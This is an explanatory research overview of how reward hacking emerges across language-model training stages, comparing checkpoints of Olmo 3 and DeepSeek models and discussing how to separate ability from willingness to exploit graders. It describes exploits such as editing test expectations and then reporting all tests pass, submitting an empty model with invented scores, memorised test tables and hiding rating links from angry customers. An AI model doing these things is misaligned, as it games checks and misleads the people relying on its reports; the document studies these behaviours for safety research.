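# Comparing training checkpoints to find where language models learn to exploit their graders

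## Training stages, graders and the rival explanations of exploitation

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a machine learning system's score without doing what its developers meant the score to measure. In language models, the clearest examples come from programming, where a model that should write a working function instead alters the tests that check it. Developers use such scores to train models as well as to evaluate them, so training can make a model more likely to repeat a trick that raises its score.

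Researchers can look for where a model learns to exploit its grader by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at different points in training. They can also fix the flaw in the scoring process, repeat a stretch of training, and see whether the habit still forms. Either method can show when exploitation becomes more common, but it is harder to establish what the model has learned. It may have acquired a collection of tricks that happened to earn reward, or a general drive for high scores, and the two look much the same on the training tasks.

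### A coding task with editable tests

Suppose a model must write a Python function that converts durations such as "1h30m" into minutes. The working folder contains a file of ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected answer, and the model may edit any file in the folder. When the model finishes, a program runs the tests and returns 1 if all ten pass and 0 otherwise. That program is the grader. A grader is any process that scores a model's output, including a second model used as a judge.

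An exploit is a way to get a high score without doing the intended task. Here the model could change an expected answer to match what its faulty function returns, mark the difficult tests as skipped, or write a function that recognises the ten inputs and returns stored answers. An exploitable grader runs the test file as the model left it. The sound version is identical except that it first restores the original file. "Sound" means only that a particular flaw has been fixed. Restoring the file stops the model from gaining by editing the tests, but the function with stored answers still passes. Catching it would require inputs that the model has not seen.

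Papers define exploits differently. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) treats reading the tests as acceptable but special-casing the expected outputs as an exploit, whether the model took them from the test file or from a worked example in the prompt. Its definition is based on acts rather than outcomes, so a run in which the model edits the test file counts as an exploit even if the model also produces a correct answer.

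That choice affects the exploit rate, which is the share of attempts at a stated set of tasks in which the model uses an exploit. If 30 of 200 attempts edit the tests, and 6 of those 30 also contain a correct function, the exploit rate is 15% if researchers count all 30 and 12% if they exclude the 6 with a correct function. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that any report of reward hacking state the unit of analysis, the model's opportunity to inspect tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs and the rule for judging an exploit. The report should also state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Researchers comparing checkpoints also need to keep the measuring conditions the same, because otherwise a change in the judging rule will look like a change in the model.

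### What each stage of training could contribute

A model could learn to exploit its grader at any of several training stages. The Olmo 3 model family is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released its data and intermediate checkpoints along with the final models.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. Text on that scale will include accounts of programmers who disable failing tests and students who cheat, and a fair amount of writing about AI systems that game their rewards. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) examines whether documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can change a model's tendency to reward hack.

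Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. Olmo 3's mid-training uses 100 billion tokens, including instruction data and written-out reasoning ("thinking traces"), some of it generated by other companies' models. The released Olmo 3 base models have already been through this phase, so they do not clearly fit the usual meaning of "base model", which is a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. If one of them exploits a grader, it may have learned to do so from model-written reasoning as well as from human-written text.

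Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. For one large set of coding examples, the Olmo 3 team sampled up to 16 responses per problem from another model, QwQ-32B, and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. This kind of filter is already a grader. If the model generating the responses has access to the tests or can predict them, a response written only to pass them will get through, and the model being trained can learn the exploit by imitation before it receives any reward.

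Preference training shows the model pairs of responses and moves it towards the preferred one. For its reasoning models, the Olmo 3 team took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model, relying on the general difference in quality. Training on these pairs could reinforce any habit more common in the stronger model's responses, along with their quality. In other methods, a judging model picks the preferred response, so training reinforces whatever features lead it to pick one response over another.

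The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In this stage, the model's own exploits can earn reward. Ettinger and colleagues experimented with two rewards for code, the percentage of tests passed and an all-or-nothing score. With the percentage, a duration function that stores three of the ten answers scores 0.3, so partial exploits receive some reward and can develop gradually. The all-or-nothing score rewards an exploit only if it passes every test.

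*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a common algorithm for this stage. The model produces a group of attempts at each prompt, and every token in an attempt gets the same "advantage", which is the attempt's score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes tokens from attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those from attempts with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit on how far one update can go. If seven of eight attempts at the duration task are honest failures and one edits the test file, the exploitable grader's scores have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the edited attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure gets −0.38. Under the sound grader, all eight attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

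The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other attempts at the same prompt. An exploit therefore gains most on tasks where honest attempts fail, and gains nothing where every attempt passes. It also gains nothing if it never appears among the samples, however well it would have scored. Implementations vary, and Olmo 3's version skips the division by the standard deviation (the edited attempt would get +0.875), discards groups with identical scores, and omits the original's penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

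### Three explanations of a high exploit rate

Suppose the model comes out of RLVR editing the tests in 40% of its attempts. One explanation is an inherited disposition, meaning that the model learned the tendency before RL, from text or from imitation. RL then left the tendency in place, or gave the model more chances to act on it by making it better at handling files. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that pretraining still shapes much of what current models do after RL, partly because many exploits that would have earned reward never came up during training, so RL could not select them.

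Another explanation is that RL reinforced exploit patterns one by one. An exploit pattern is a specific habit of exploitation that the model learned through reward or imitation and that requires no belief about a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always adds a skip marker to difficult tests without ever reasoning about reward. Much simpler systems also learn exploit patterns. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent with no concept of a score learned to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Mallen and Shlegeris call a bundle of motivations that together earn high reward a "kludge", and a follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists hardcoded test cases and sycophantic remarks to the user as typical components.

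The remaining explanation is a score drive, a general tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards, which papers often call reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog post, defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper also reports evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking. Its definition includes models that pursue scores for a further purpose, such as avoiding modification, and allows a model to have the drive in coding tasks but not in conversation.

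There are theoretical reasons to expect training to produce a general drive to score well rather than a collection of habits. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that habits do badly in an unfamiliar training environment, where none yet fits. If the model already knows which actions would score well there, RL strengthens whatever part of it acts on that knowledge, and over many environments this general tendency should gain more than any single habit. They also give the counterargument that developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case a few habits would suffice, and that habits are faster than reasoning about a grader. Which outcome is more likely therefore depends largely on how varied the graders in training are. Knowing that training rewards high scores isn't enough to settle the question, since Mallen and Shlegeris, like Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, place both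 reward-seekers and kludges among the families of motivation that training favours most.

The explanations can also combine. An inherited tendency may lead the model to edit a test file for the first time, and GRPO then reinforces that behavior. Several patterns may merge into something like "get the tests to pass", which involves beliefs about tests but none about a grader. Højmark and colleagues concede that their concept has no sharp boundary, and a broad enough exploit pattern would be hard to tell from a narrow score drive.

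### The same transcript from different causes

In one run of the duration task, the model writes a function and runs the tests. Nine pass, but the test for "45s" fails because the function ignores seconds and returns 0 instead of 0.75. The model opens the test file, changes the expected value from 0.75 to 0, runs the tests again and reports that all ten pass.

A model with an inherited disposition could edit a failing test because its training text is full of programmers who do so, often for good reason. A model with an exploit pattern could do it because similar edits after failed tests have earned reward before. A model with a score drive could do it because it has worked out that its score depends on the test file. The transcript is the same in each case, and GRPO would assign it the same advantage. The model's written reasoning may not help much to distinguish these explanations, since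 a remark that the tests need to pass fits all three. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and it can presumably also repeat talk about graders from its training data.

The explanations predict different behaviour when the task changes, for example when the model writes a literature summary that a judging model will score. If the model learned a habit of editing tests, its exploit rate should drop because there is no test file to edit, unless training also rewarded some habit suited to summaries. A score drive would carry over, and the model would look for whatever it thinks the judge favours, perhaps a confident tone or a long list of references. An inherited disposition predicts, less specifically, that the model would cut the corners that people and earlier models tend to cut when they summarise.

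If the model in the duration task comes to believe that the grader restores the original tests, a score drive no longer gives it a reason to edit them, but a fixed habit may lead it to keep doing so. With a sound grader, even a model with a strong score drive can do honest work on every attempt, so a low exploit rate is poor evidence that the drive is absent. A high exploit rate doesn't show that the drive is present either, because an exploit pattern can raise the rate without it.

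How developers should respond to a high exploit rate depends on which explanation is correct. Repairing the grader stops it from rewarding the exploit, and cleaning the training data addresses imitation. Neither necessarily removes a drive to score well, because a model with that drive can earn full reward from a sound grader. The drive may still cause trouble later, when the grader is flawed or nobody is grading.

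### Changing a belief and measuring the effect

A score drive, unlike an exploit pattern, depends on the model's beliefs about the grader, so researchers can look for one by changing those beliefs. Stating a new claim in the prompt is a weak way to do this, since a capable model may disbelieve it or treat it as a test. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) instead changes beliefs through training. Researchers describe a world in which some claim is true, a language model expands the description into thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, and the model under study trains on them as it would on pretraining text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) judge belief by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements, rather than only by whether it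 repeats the claim. The method is less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. In work on graders, the documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show a model acting on it, because the model under study might copy the behaviour. A model that learns that the grader rewards some coding style may also infer that users like it. Contrastive SDF addresses this by training two copies of a checkpoint on opposite claims and comparing how they behave. One copy learns that the grader rewards the style and users want its opposite, and the other learns the reverse.

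Researchers often express such differences, and other changes in exploit rates, in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the rate. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while a rise from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 because the odds roughly double. In plain percentages both are one-point rises, which makes the early growth of a rare exploit easy to miss. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so Højmark and colleagues use a smoothed rate, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With no exploits in 300 attempts, the smoothed rate is 1/302 and the log-odds are about −5.7. The scale magnifies chance variation as well as real change. In 300 attempts, 1% and 2% are three exploits and six, a difference that could easily be luck.

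## Choosing which checkpoints to compare

A difference in exploit rate between two checkpoints could come from anything developers did to only one of them, so the choice of checkpoints limits what a comparison can show. Researchers can compare successive checkpoints of one training run, sibling models that share a base model, or the stages of a model family whose developer has published a checkpoint from every training stage.

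Comparing successive checkpoints from the same run holds the most factors fixed. Suppose a team trains the model in the duration task with RL and saves it after 100 steps and again after 200. Both checkpoints have the same base model, SFT data and grader, so if the exploit rate rises from 5% to 20%, something in the second 100 steps raised it. The flaw in the grader is the obvious explanation, but extra practice at handling files could also have contributed, and the model would have got that practice under a sound grader too. The comparison also can't show what the model learned before the run began.

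Sibling models share their pretraining and differ in what follows. A difference in how often they exploit graders shows that post-training matters, but post-training may include several datasets, algorithms and graders, any of which could be responsible. When checkpoints from every stage are public, researchers can measure the exploitation rate after each stage and narrow the cause to the stage where the rate changes. Each stage still has its own data, training objective and prompt format, so finding that SFT raised the rate doesn't show which of these was responsible.

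### The DeepSeek siblings

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two DeepSeek models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and a pretrained base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek gave V3 what Thaman calls "SFT-focused" post-training, and trained R1-Zero by RL directly from the base model. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

The benchmark gives each model a sandbox with a command line, a Python interpreter and access to files, and allows 15 minutes per task. The prompt describes the task and does not mention evaluation or oversight. There are four families of tasks, each with six steps:

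- **Data pipeline:** clean event logs, extract features, then train and evaluate a small model.
- **Log forensics:** find an anomaly in a large service log, trace its cause and write a script to fix it.
- **Performance optimisation:** speed up a program without changing what it computes.
- **Multi-file reconstruction:** rebuild a dataset from fragments and repair it.

Models attempt the steps individually or in chains of up to seven, where later steps need the output of earlier ones. The steps can be solved honestly or through shortcuts. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a model and report how well it performed. R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, found that it never loads the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented scores.

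A program outside the sandbox recomputes the right answers. Separately, fixed rules search the log of commands and file accesses for six kinds of exploit, including reading leaked answers, tampering with the checking code and faking intermediate results. A run can therefore count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

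Each model contributed about 275 scored runs (240 single steps and 35 chains), so V3's rate amounts to roughly two runs and R1-Zero's to 38. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%, so chance is an implausible explanation for the gap. R1-Zero's rate is higher than V3's in every family, ranging from 12.1% in data pipelines to 15.8% in performance optimisation. V3's family rates of 0.4% to 0.8% cannot simply be the share of runs with an exploit, because each family has roughly 69 runs and a single exploit would already give 1.4%. V3's overall rate is therefore safer to use.

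The size of the gap also depends on the tasks. On harder versions, with more data and tighter limits but the same available exploits, V3's rate rises to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. The gap grows from 13.3 to 18.4 in percentage points but shrinks from 3.3 to 2.0 in log-odds. The environment matters even more. When Thaman hardened the environment by removing the leaked metadata, protecting the checking code and verifying intermediate steps, the average exploit rate across all thirteen models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success. Checkpoints tested in different environments are therefore not comparable.

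### Why the sibling gap is not a clean ablation

An ablation changes one component of a system and keeps the rest the same. Thaman calls the DeepSeek comparison strong evidence of an association but does not call it a clean ablation, because the models' entire post-training differs, not just whether it included RL. V3, unlike R1-Zero, was trained on example responses showing how an assistant should behave. This training could have suppressed exploits in V3 even if RL had done nothing to encourage them in R1-Zero.

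Although DeepSeek-V3 is labeled "SFT-focused", its technical report describes an RL stage after SFT, which used GRPO with rule-based rewards and a reward model. The report also describes SFT data that included reasoning distilled from an R1-series model. The comparison is therefore between a model trained with SFT followed by some RL and a model trained with RL alone. It can't show what happens when a developer adds RL to a model that has had none.

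The results don't include the base model that R1-Zero and V3 both started from. If that model would have exploited in 10% of runs, then RL raised the rate by about 4 points in R1-Zero, and V3's post-training lowered it by more than 9. If its rate were 0.5%, RL would account for nearly the whole gap between the two models. The published figures fit both possibilities, and measuring the base model would help to decide between them. However, base models often fail to follow instructions or use tools, so a low rate could mean only that the model didn't get far enough in the task to exploit anything.

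Thaman finds a difference in the same direction at three other developers. OpenAI's GPT-4o exploited in 0.9% of runs, compared with 6.8% to 11.8% for four OpenAI models trained extensively with RL to reason. The rates were 0.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Thaman does not claim that these correlations between finished products rule out differences in capability or training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the newer model's lower rate could reflect later work to prevent exploits rather than a smaller role for RL. If each developer's result were equally likely to go in either direction, all three would match the prediction by chance one time in eight.

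### What Olmo 3 makes public

The Olmo 3 release includes the intermediate checkpoints that the DeepSeek comparison lacks. Ettinger and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model goes through pretraining, mid-training, and then a long-context extension, which trains it on longer documents until it can handle about 65,000 tokens at once. The result is Olmo 3 Base, which is then trained separately into the other models in the family.

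Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning, goes through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then RLVR. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without written reasoning, starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and goes through its own SFT, DPO and RL stages. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and starts RL directly from the base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

| Checkpoints to compare | Question the pair can answer | What else differs |
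|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining and end of mid-training | Does specialised data, some of it model-written, change the exploit rate? | Ability in maths and code rises sharply |
| Before and after the long-context extension | Does this short stage change the rate? | Two thirds of its data comes from the mid-training mix |
| Base and Think SFT | Does imitation bring in exploits? | The model also learns to follow instructions and to write out its reasoning |
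| Think SFT and Think DPO | Do the preference pairs raise or lower the rate? | With only one DPO checkpoint public, the timing is unknown |
| Think DPO and successive RLVR checkpoints | When during RL does the rate change? | Several graders act at once |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Does more of the same RL change the rate? | Very little in training, though many abilities change |
| Base and RL-Zero | Can RL raise the rate without SFT or DPO? | Ability on the trained tasks rises too |
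| RL-Zero Code and RL-Zero Math | Does the effect depend on the kind of grader? | The tasks differ along with the graders |

The RLVR stage needs particular care because several graders score the responses to its roughly 105,000 prompts. A program checks mathematical answers, unit tests check code, functions check whether responses follow instructions, and a judging model scores chat. If the exploit rate rises during RLVR, the rise alone does not show which grader caused it. The 7-billion-parameter RL-Zero models can help, because the team trained separate versions on maths, code, instruction-following and chat, and another on a mixture.

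In the duration task, the model can edit the tests. Olmo 3 could not have learned to do this during RLVR because its code tests run on a remote service. It could still have learned to write code for the inputs it expects the tests to contain. Other researchers have since trained Olmo 3 on deliberately exploitable tasks or tested it for a score drive.

The published checkpoint at the end of a stage is sometimes an average of several models rather than the last point of a single run. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team averaged the weights of two mid-training runs with different random seeds, and later averaged the last three checkpoints of the long-context extension. The final Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates. Averaging can itself change behaviour, so if the exploit rate jumps between the last checkpoint of a run and the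 merged model, researchers should test the models that went into the merge before attributing the jump to training data.

Ettinger and colleagues also ran an experiment with a better design for studying how stages interact. They applied 1,000 steps of RLVR to the 7-billion-parameter model, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. Average benchmark scores rose from 70.1 to 71.9 without DPO and from 72.7 to 74.1 with it. Comparing exploit rates across the same four models could show whether DPO changes RL's effect on the exploit rate, which a single sequence of stages cannot show. One small flaw is that the team chose prompts that were difficult for each run's starting checkpoint, so the two runs did not train on identical data.

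As another control, the team trained the base model with random rewards, and its benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. In a study of exploitation, this control would show how far the exploit rate drifts when the reward doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

### Following one behaviour through the stages

Researchers have used the Olmo 3 checkpoints to trace verbalised evaluation awareness, in which a model says in its written reasoning that it may be under test. This behaviour differs from exploiting a grader, but the method is the same. They gave the checkpoints the same 444 harmful or adversarial requests, with eight attempts at each, and used a judging model to flag any reasoning that contained such a remark.

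The rate was about 1% at the last pretraining checkpoint. It was much higher during SFT, fell sharply at the DPO checkpoint, and rose again during RLVR, increasing by a factor of about 1.5 on average between steps 50 and 2,300. Comparing only the base model and the finished model would have missed both the rise under SFT and the fall under DPO.

The public training data help explain the high rate under SFT. Among the SFT responses to 6,735 safety prompts that also appear in the DPO dataset, 21% contain a remark about being tested. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote those responses, so Olmo 3 probably learned to make such remarks by imitation.

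The fall under DPO is harder to explain. On the same prompts, 8% of the preferred responses contain the remark, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. One suggestion was that the rate fell because 8% is lower than the 21% in the SFT data. However, DPO trains on the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, not on the absolute rate. Suppose the remark were the only feature that mattered and occurred independently in the two responses. Training would then settle where the log-odds of the remark had changed by

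(log-odds of 8% − log-odds of 1.6%) / β ≈ 1.68 / β,

where β is a positive constant that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The change is positive, so DPO should have made the remark more common, whatever its rate in the SFT data. The actual fall must come from something this simple model leaves out, perhaps another feature of the preferred responses that tends to displace talk of testing. The trace identifies the stage at which the behaviour changed, but the cause remains unknown.

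It also shows how easily skipping a stage can lead to the wrong conclusion. The rate was about 1% at the end of pretraining but about 15% for the base model at the start of SFT. Mid-training and the long-context extension happen between those two points, and the original trace did not measure either. In an informal follow-up that tested checkpoints from both stages, most of the jump came with the long-context extension. Anyone who had compared only the last pretraining checkpoint with an SFT checkpoint would have attributed the whole rise to SFT.

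About 66% of the tokens in the long-context extension come from the mid-training mix, and the rest come from long scientific papers, some with inserted tasks. If the jump occurs in this stage, the cause could be the papers, the tasks or further training on the mid-training data. A short stage can also have a large effect. Mid-training accounts for less than 2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's training tokens, yet it raised the average maths score from 23.5 to 59.8.

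Early checkpoints are also harder to compare because a pretrained model does not reliably produce reasoning in the expected format. The share of attempts with usable reasoning rose from 0% to 68% over pretraining, so the researchers calculated the rate both among all attempts and among only those with usable reasoning. Exploit rates need similar treatment because a model can't edit the test file if it can't open it.

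Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B are the most closely matched pair in the family. Ettinger and colleagues made the later model by continuing the same RL run from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same prompts. Verbalised evaluation awareness roughly doubled between the two on a wider collection of safety tests, so the extra RL was almost certainly responsible. But the same steps also raised the model's safety score from 68.8 to 83.6 and its score on one instruction-following benchmark from 47.6 to 68.1. The model's attempts during RLVR are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether attempts that mentioned testing earned more reward.

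### Earlier exposure to RL and to other models

A model may also bring habits from earlier training that the researchers can't see. For example, they might train a recent instruction-tuned model with an exploitable grader. The model's exploit rate may climb sooner if its developer had already used RLVR and the model learned then that it can game tests, or stay low for longer if the developer had penalised exploits. Either way, the researchers would attribute the curve to their own grader when it partly reflects the developer's.

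Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, chose their models to avoid this problem. They used GRPO to train Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems, and allowed the models to rewrite the function that tests their code. They describe these models as the last generation of instruction-tuned models before RLVR became a standard part of post-training. They argue that earlier RL could interact with reward hacking or mask it, and that any hacking in these two models must come from the GRPO training.

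Their results do not fully support that conclusion. From the first step, the model tried to rewrite the test function in a large share of its attempts, before RL had time to teach it this habit. Most of these rewrites failed. Choosing a model without earlier RLVR removes only one possible source of an inherited tendency to exploit the grader, so it is important to measure the exploit rate before the run starts, even in an older model.

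As a check, Wu and Tang repeated the training on two Qwen3 models that had already been through RL. These ended with exploit rates of 79.0% and 75.2%, compared with 78.9% for Llama and 99.9% for Phi. The similar final rates suggest that the behaviour is not limited to older models, but the earlier RL could still have changed how quickly the exploits spread.

Older models also have a drawback, because their honest attempts fail so often that they may learn exploits more readily than a stronger model would on the same problems. When Wu and Tang trained two older models, Phi and Llama, without access to the test function, Phi solved 15.2% of the held-out programming problems and Llama solved 6.8%.

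Distilled data, meaning training text written by another model, is harder to avoid. Olmo 3 trained on it in mid-training, SFT and DPO. Several of the models that wrote it, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, had been trained with RL to reason. In Thaman's benchmark, o4-mini used an exploit in 8.4% of runs.

That figure means that Olmo 3 RL-Zero applies RL to a model that has already learned from AI-written text as well as human writing. The text o4-mini wrote for Olmo 3 does not necessarily contain exploits. Much of it concerns mathematics and small programming problems, and the team filtered part of it for correct answers. Unlike with most other model families, researchers can search the training data for exploits, so they can investigate this exposure even though they can't remove it from the finished model.

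### A procedure for choosing

1. **State the question as one difference in training.** "Does RL with this grader raise the exploit rate?" calls for checkpoints from before and during that RL run. Two finished models from different pipelines will not answer it.
2. **Include the common starting point.** If the comparison involves siblings, test their base model too, and record how often it can complete the task at all.
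3. **List every stage between the checkpoints.** Measure the rate at each boundary, including short stages such as a long-context extension. Where the developer merged checkpoints, test the models on both sides of the merge.
4. **Trace earlier exposure.** Find out whether the starting model has had RL, with what graders, and which other models wrote its training data. If the developer has not documented this, consider an older model or a fully open family.
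5. **Keep the measurement the same.** Use the same tasks, tools, prompts, sampling settings and judge for every checkpoint, and report failures to follow the format separately.
6. **Match the claim to the pair.** Describe a gap between siblings as an association. To attribute a change to a particular grader, repeat the RL run from the same checkpoint and change only the grader.

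## Separating the ability to exploit from the willingness

Comparing even a well-chosen pair of checkpoints can mislead, because a low exploit rate doesn't always mean a model is unwilling to exploit its grader. A base model may lack the skill, and a much stronger checkpoint may not need to, because its first honest attempt passes the tests. Neither rate shows what the model would do if it knew an exploit but couldn't find an honest solution.

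### Reaching, finding and using an exploit

The exploit rate is the product of three probabilities:

exploit rate = P(reach) × P(find, given reach) × P(use, given find)

An attempt reaches the opportunity when the model gets to a point where an exploit would raise its score. In the duration task, that means it has written a function, run the tests and seen at least one fail. The model finds the exploit if it works out a trick it can carry out, such as changing an expected answer. It uses the exploit if it then carries out the trick. Willingness is the probability that the model uses an exploit once it has found it.

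The figures below are invented. They describe three checkpoints from one training run. Each checkpoint makes 1,000 attempts and uses exactly half of the exploits it finds.

| Invented checkpoint | Reaches the opportunity | Finds the exploit | Uses it | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 200 | 20 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Middle | 600 | 480 | 240 | 24.0% |
| Late | 100 | 90 | 45 | 4.5% |

The early checkpoint rarely gets its code to run, and when a test fails, it seldom identifies editing the file as an option. The middle checkpoint handles files well but still writes faulty functions. The late checkpoint solves most tasks without exploiting the grader. Willingness did not change across the three checkpoints, but anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that training taught the model to exploit and that later training partly reversed this.

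With real models, the ability to find an exploit is hard to measure separately from the willingness to use it. A model may find an exploit without leaving a trace in the transcript, and a model inclined to exploit will probably search harder, so willingness can also affect whether it finds one.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, ran into these problems when they compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after RL for reasoning in eight settings, each with a built-in exploit. In every pair, the later model exploited more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was between Olmo 3 Think's SFT checkpoint and the finished 32-billion-parameter model. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

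Part of the increase in exploitation in coding probably reflects greater ability. In one coding setting, the model works through a folder of tasks from the command line. One task file is empty, and the exploit is to invent an answer for it. Models from before RL had more trouble making progress on these tasks, which sometimes left them unable to use the exploit. Because the Olmo models had no training in tool use, the researchers left them out of this setting. Later models also mentioned available exploits more often, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models noticed more exploits or only wrote about them more often.

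Exploiting the grader takes much less skill in other settings. In a multiple-choice setting, the prompt identifies the wrong answer that will probably score highest, so the model almost always reaches and finds the exploit, and the exploit rate mostly measures whether the model uses it. In a customer service setting, a model can protect its ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. The researchers subtract the rate at which it omits the link with friendly customers, to account for forgetting. But they count negative differences as zero, so when the true difference is near zero, chance tends to push the measure up. The 43% rise outside coding is smaller than the 301% rise but is better evidence that RL changed willingness.

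Honest failure can also look like exploitation. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combine those features. It defines reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Almost every model came close to a perfect visible score, and this gap was smaller for models with higher general ability because they passed more of the hidden tests. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which is clearly an exploit. But an agent that honestly builds each feature and fails to make them work together also gets a positive gap. The smaller gaps of stronger models therefore show better engineering, and could arise without any change in willingness to exploit.

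To separate ability from willingness, researchers have to examine what the model did. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) labelled 60 attempts by a small Llama model by replaying each one and repairing its final state to see how much of the score was real. Small monitoring models could not tell the exploits from honest failures with the same inflated score. A stronger monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged only one of 35 honest failures and ranked an exploit above an honest failure about 80% of the time, though the second figure is uncertain because there were only 14 exploits. It never flagged an exploit that its prompt did not name, even when it described the action correctly. A fixed check with two rules caught every known exploit, so simple rules may work better for known flaws.

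### Telling the model to look for exploits

A direct way to measure a checkpoint's ability to exploit its grader is to prompt it to look for exploits. If it often succeeds when prompted but rarely exploits the grader by default, inability can't explain the low default rate.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports a comparison of this kind. The group built djinn, a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, with a secure grader for comparison. The problem descriptions contain hints, presented as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle deduce the flaw. The group fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13.

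Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the held-out exploits when prompted to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

If we assume that a model told to look for exploits uses every one it finds, and that the instruction doesn't change P(reach) or P(find), then its exploit rate with the instruction is P(reach) × P(find). Dividing the rate without the instruction by this rate gives the model's willingness, which is about 0.71 for GPT-OSS and less than 0.14 for Qwen. Under these assumptions, the two models are equally able to exploit, but GPT-OSS is at least five times as willing.

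An instruction to look for exploits gives the model permission to use them, but it also directs the model's attention to them. Qwen may be just as ready as GPT-OSS to use an exploit it comes across, but not look for one unless told to. The comparison rules out lack of skill as the explanation for Qwen's low rate, but it doesn't show whether Qwen fails to look for exploits or declines to use them. The models could also have different strengths despite equal totals, since two models can each find 35% of the exploits without finding the same ones. Because the models were fine-tuned on exploits, the result shows how far that training carried over to new exploits, not how the released models behave.

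EleutherAI also found that honest failures could be counted as exploits. Some of the flawed graders had too few tests and passed honest but buggy code, and these passes made up many of the apparent exploits in one RL run. The smaller Qwen 3 4B did well on the "inadequate test coverage" exploit partly because its honest code missed edge cases.

The told rate is useful only if it is well above zero. The model card *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (EleutherAI, 2026) gives an exploit rate of only 0.9% for the unmodified Qwen3-8B on djinn with a prompt that asks for exploits and describes the flawed grader. A low rate without the prompt could not be used to judge the model's willingness, because it hardly ever succeeds when asked.

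Researchers can also show a model a finished exploit and test whether the model understands it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used GRPO to train models with a flawed test program, then showed them a fixed set of solutions that pass the flawed tests but fail the real task. They asked each model whether the solution was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and by what mechanism. Their recognition score is the share of these solutions for which judging models rated all three answers highly.

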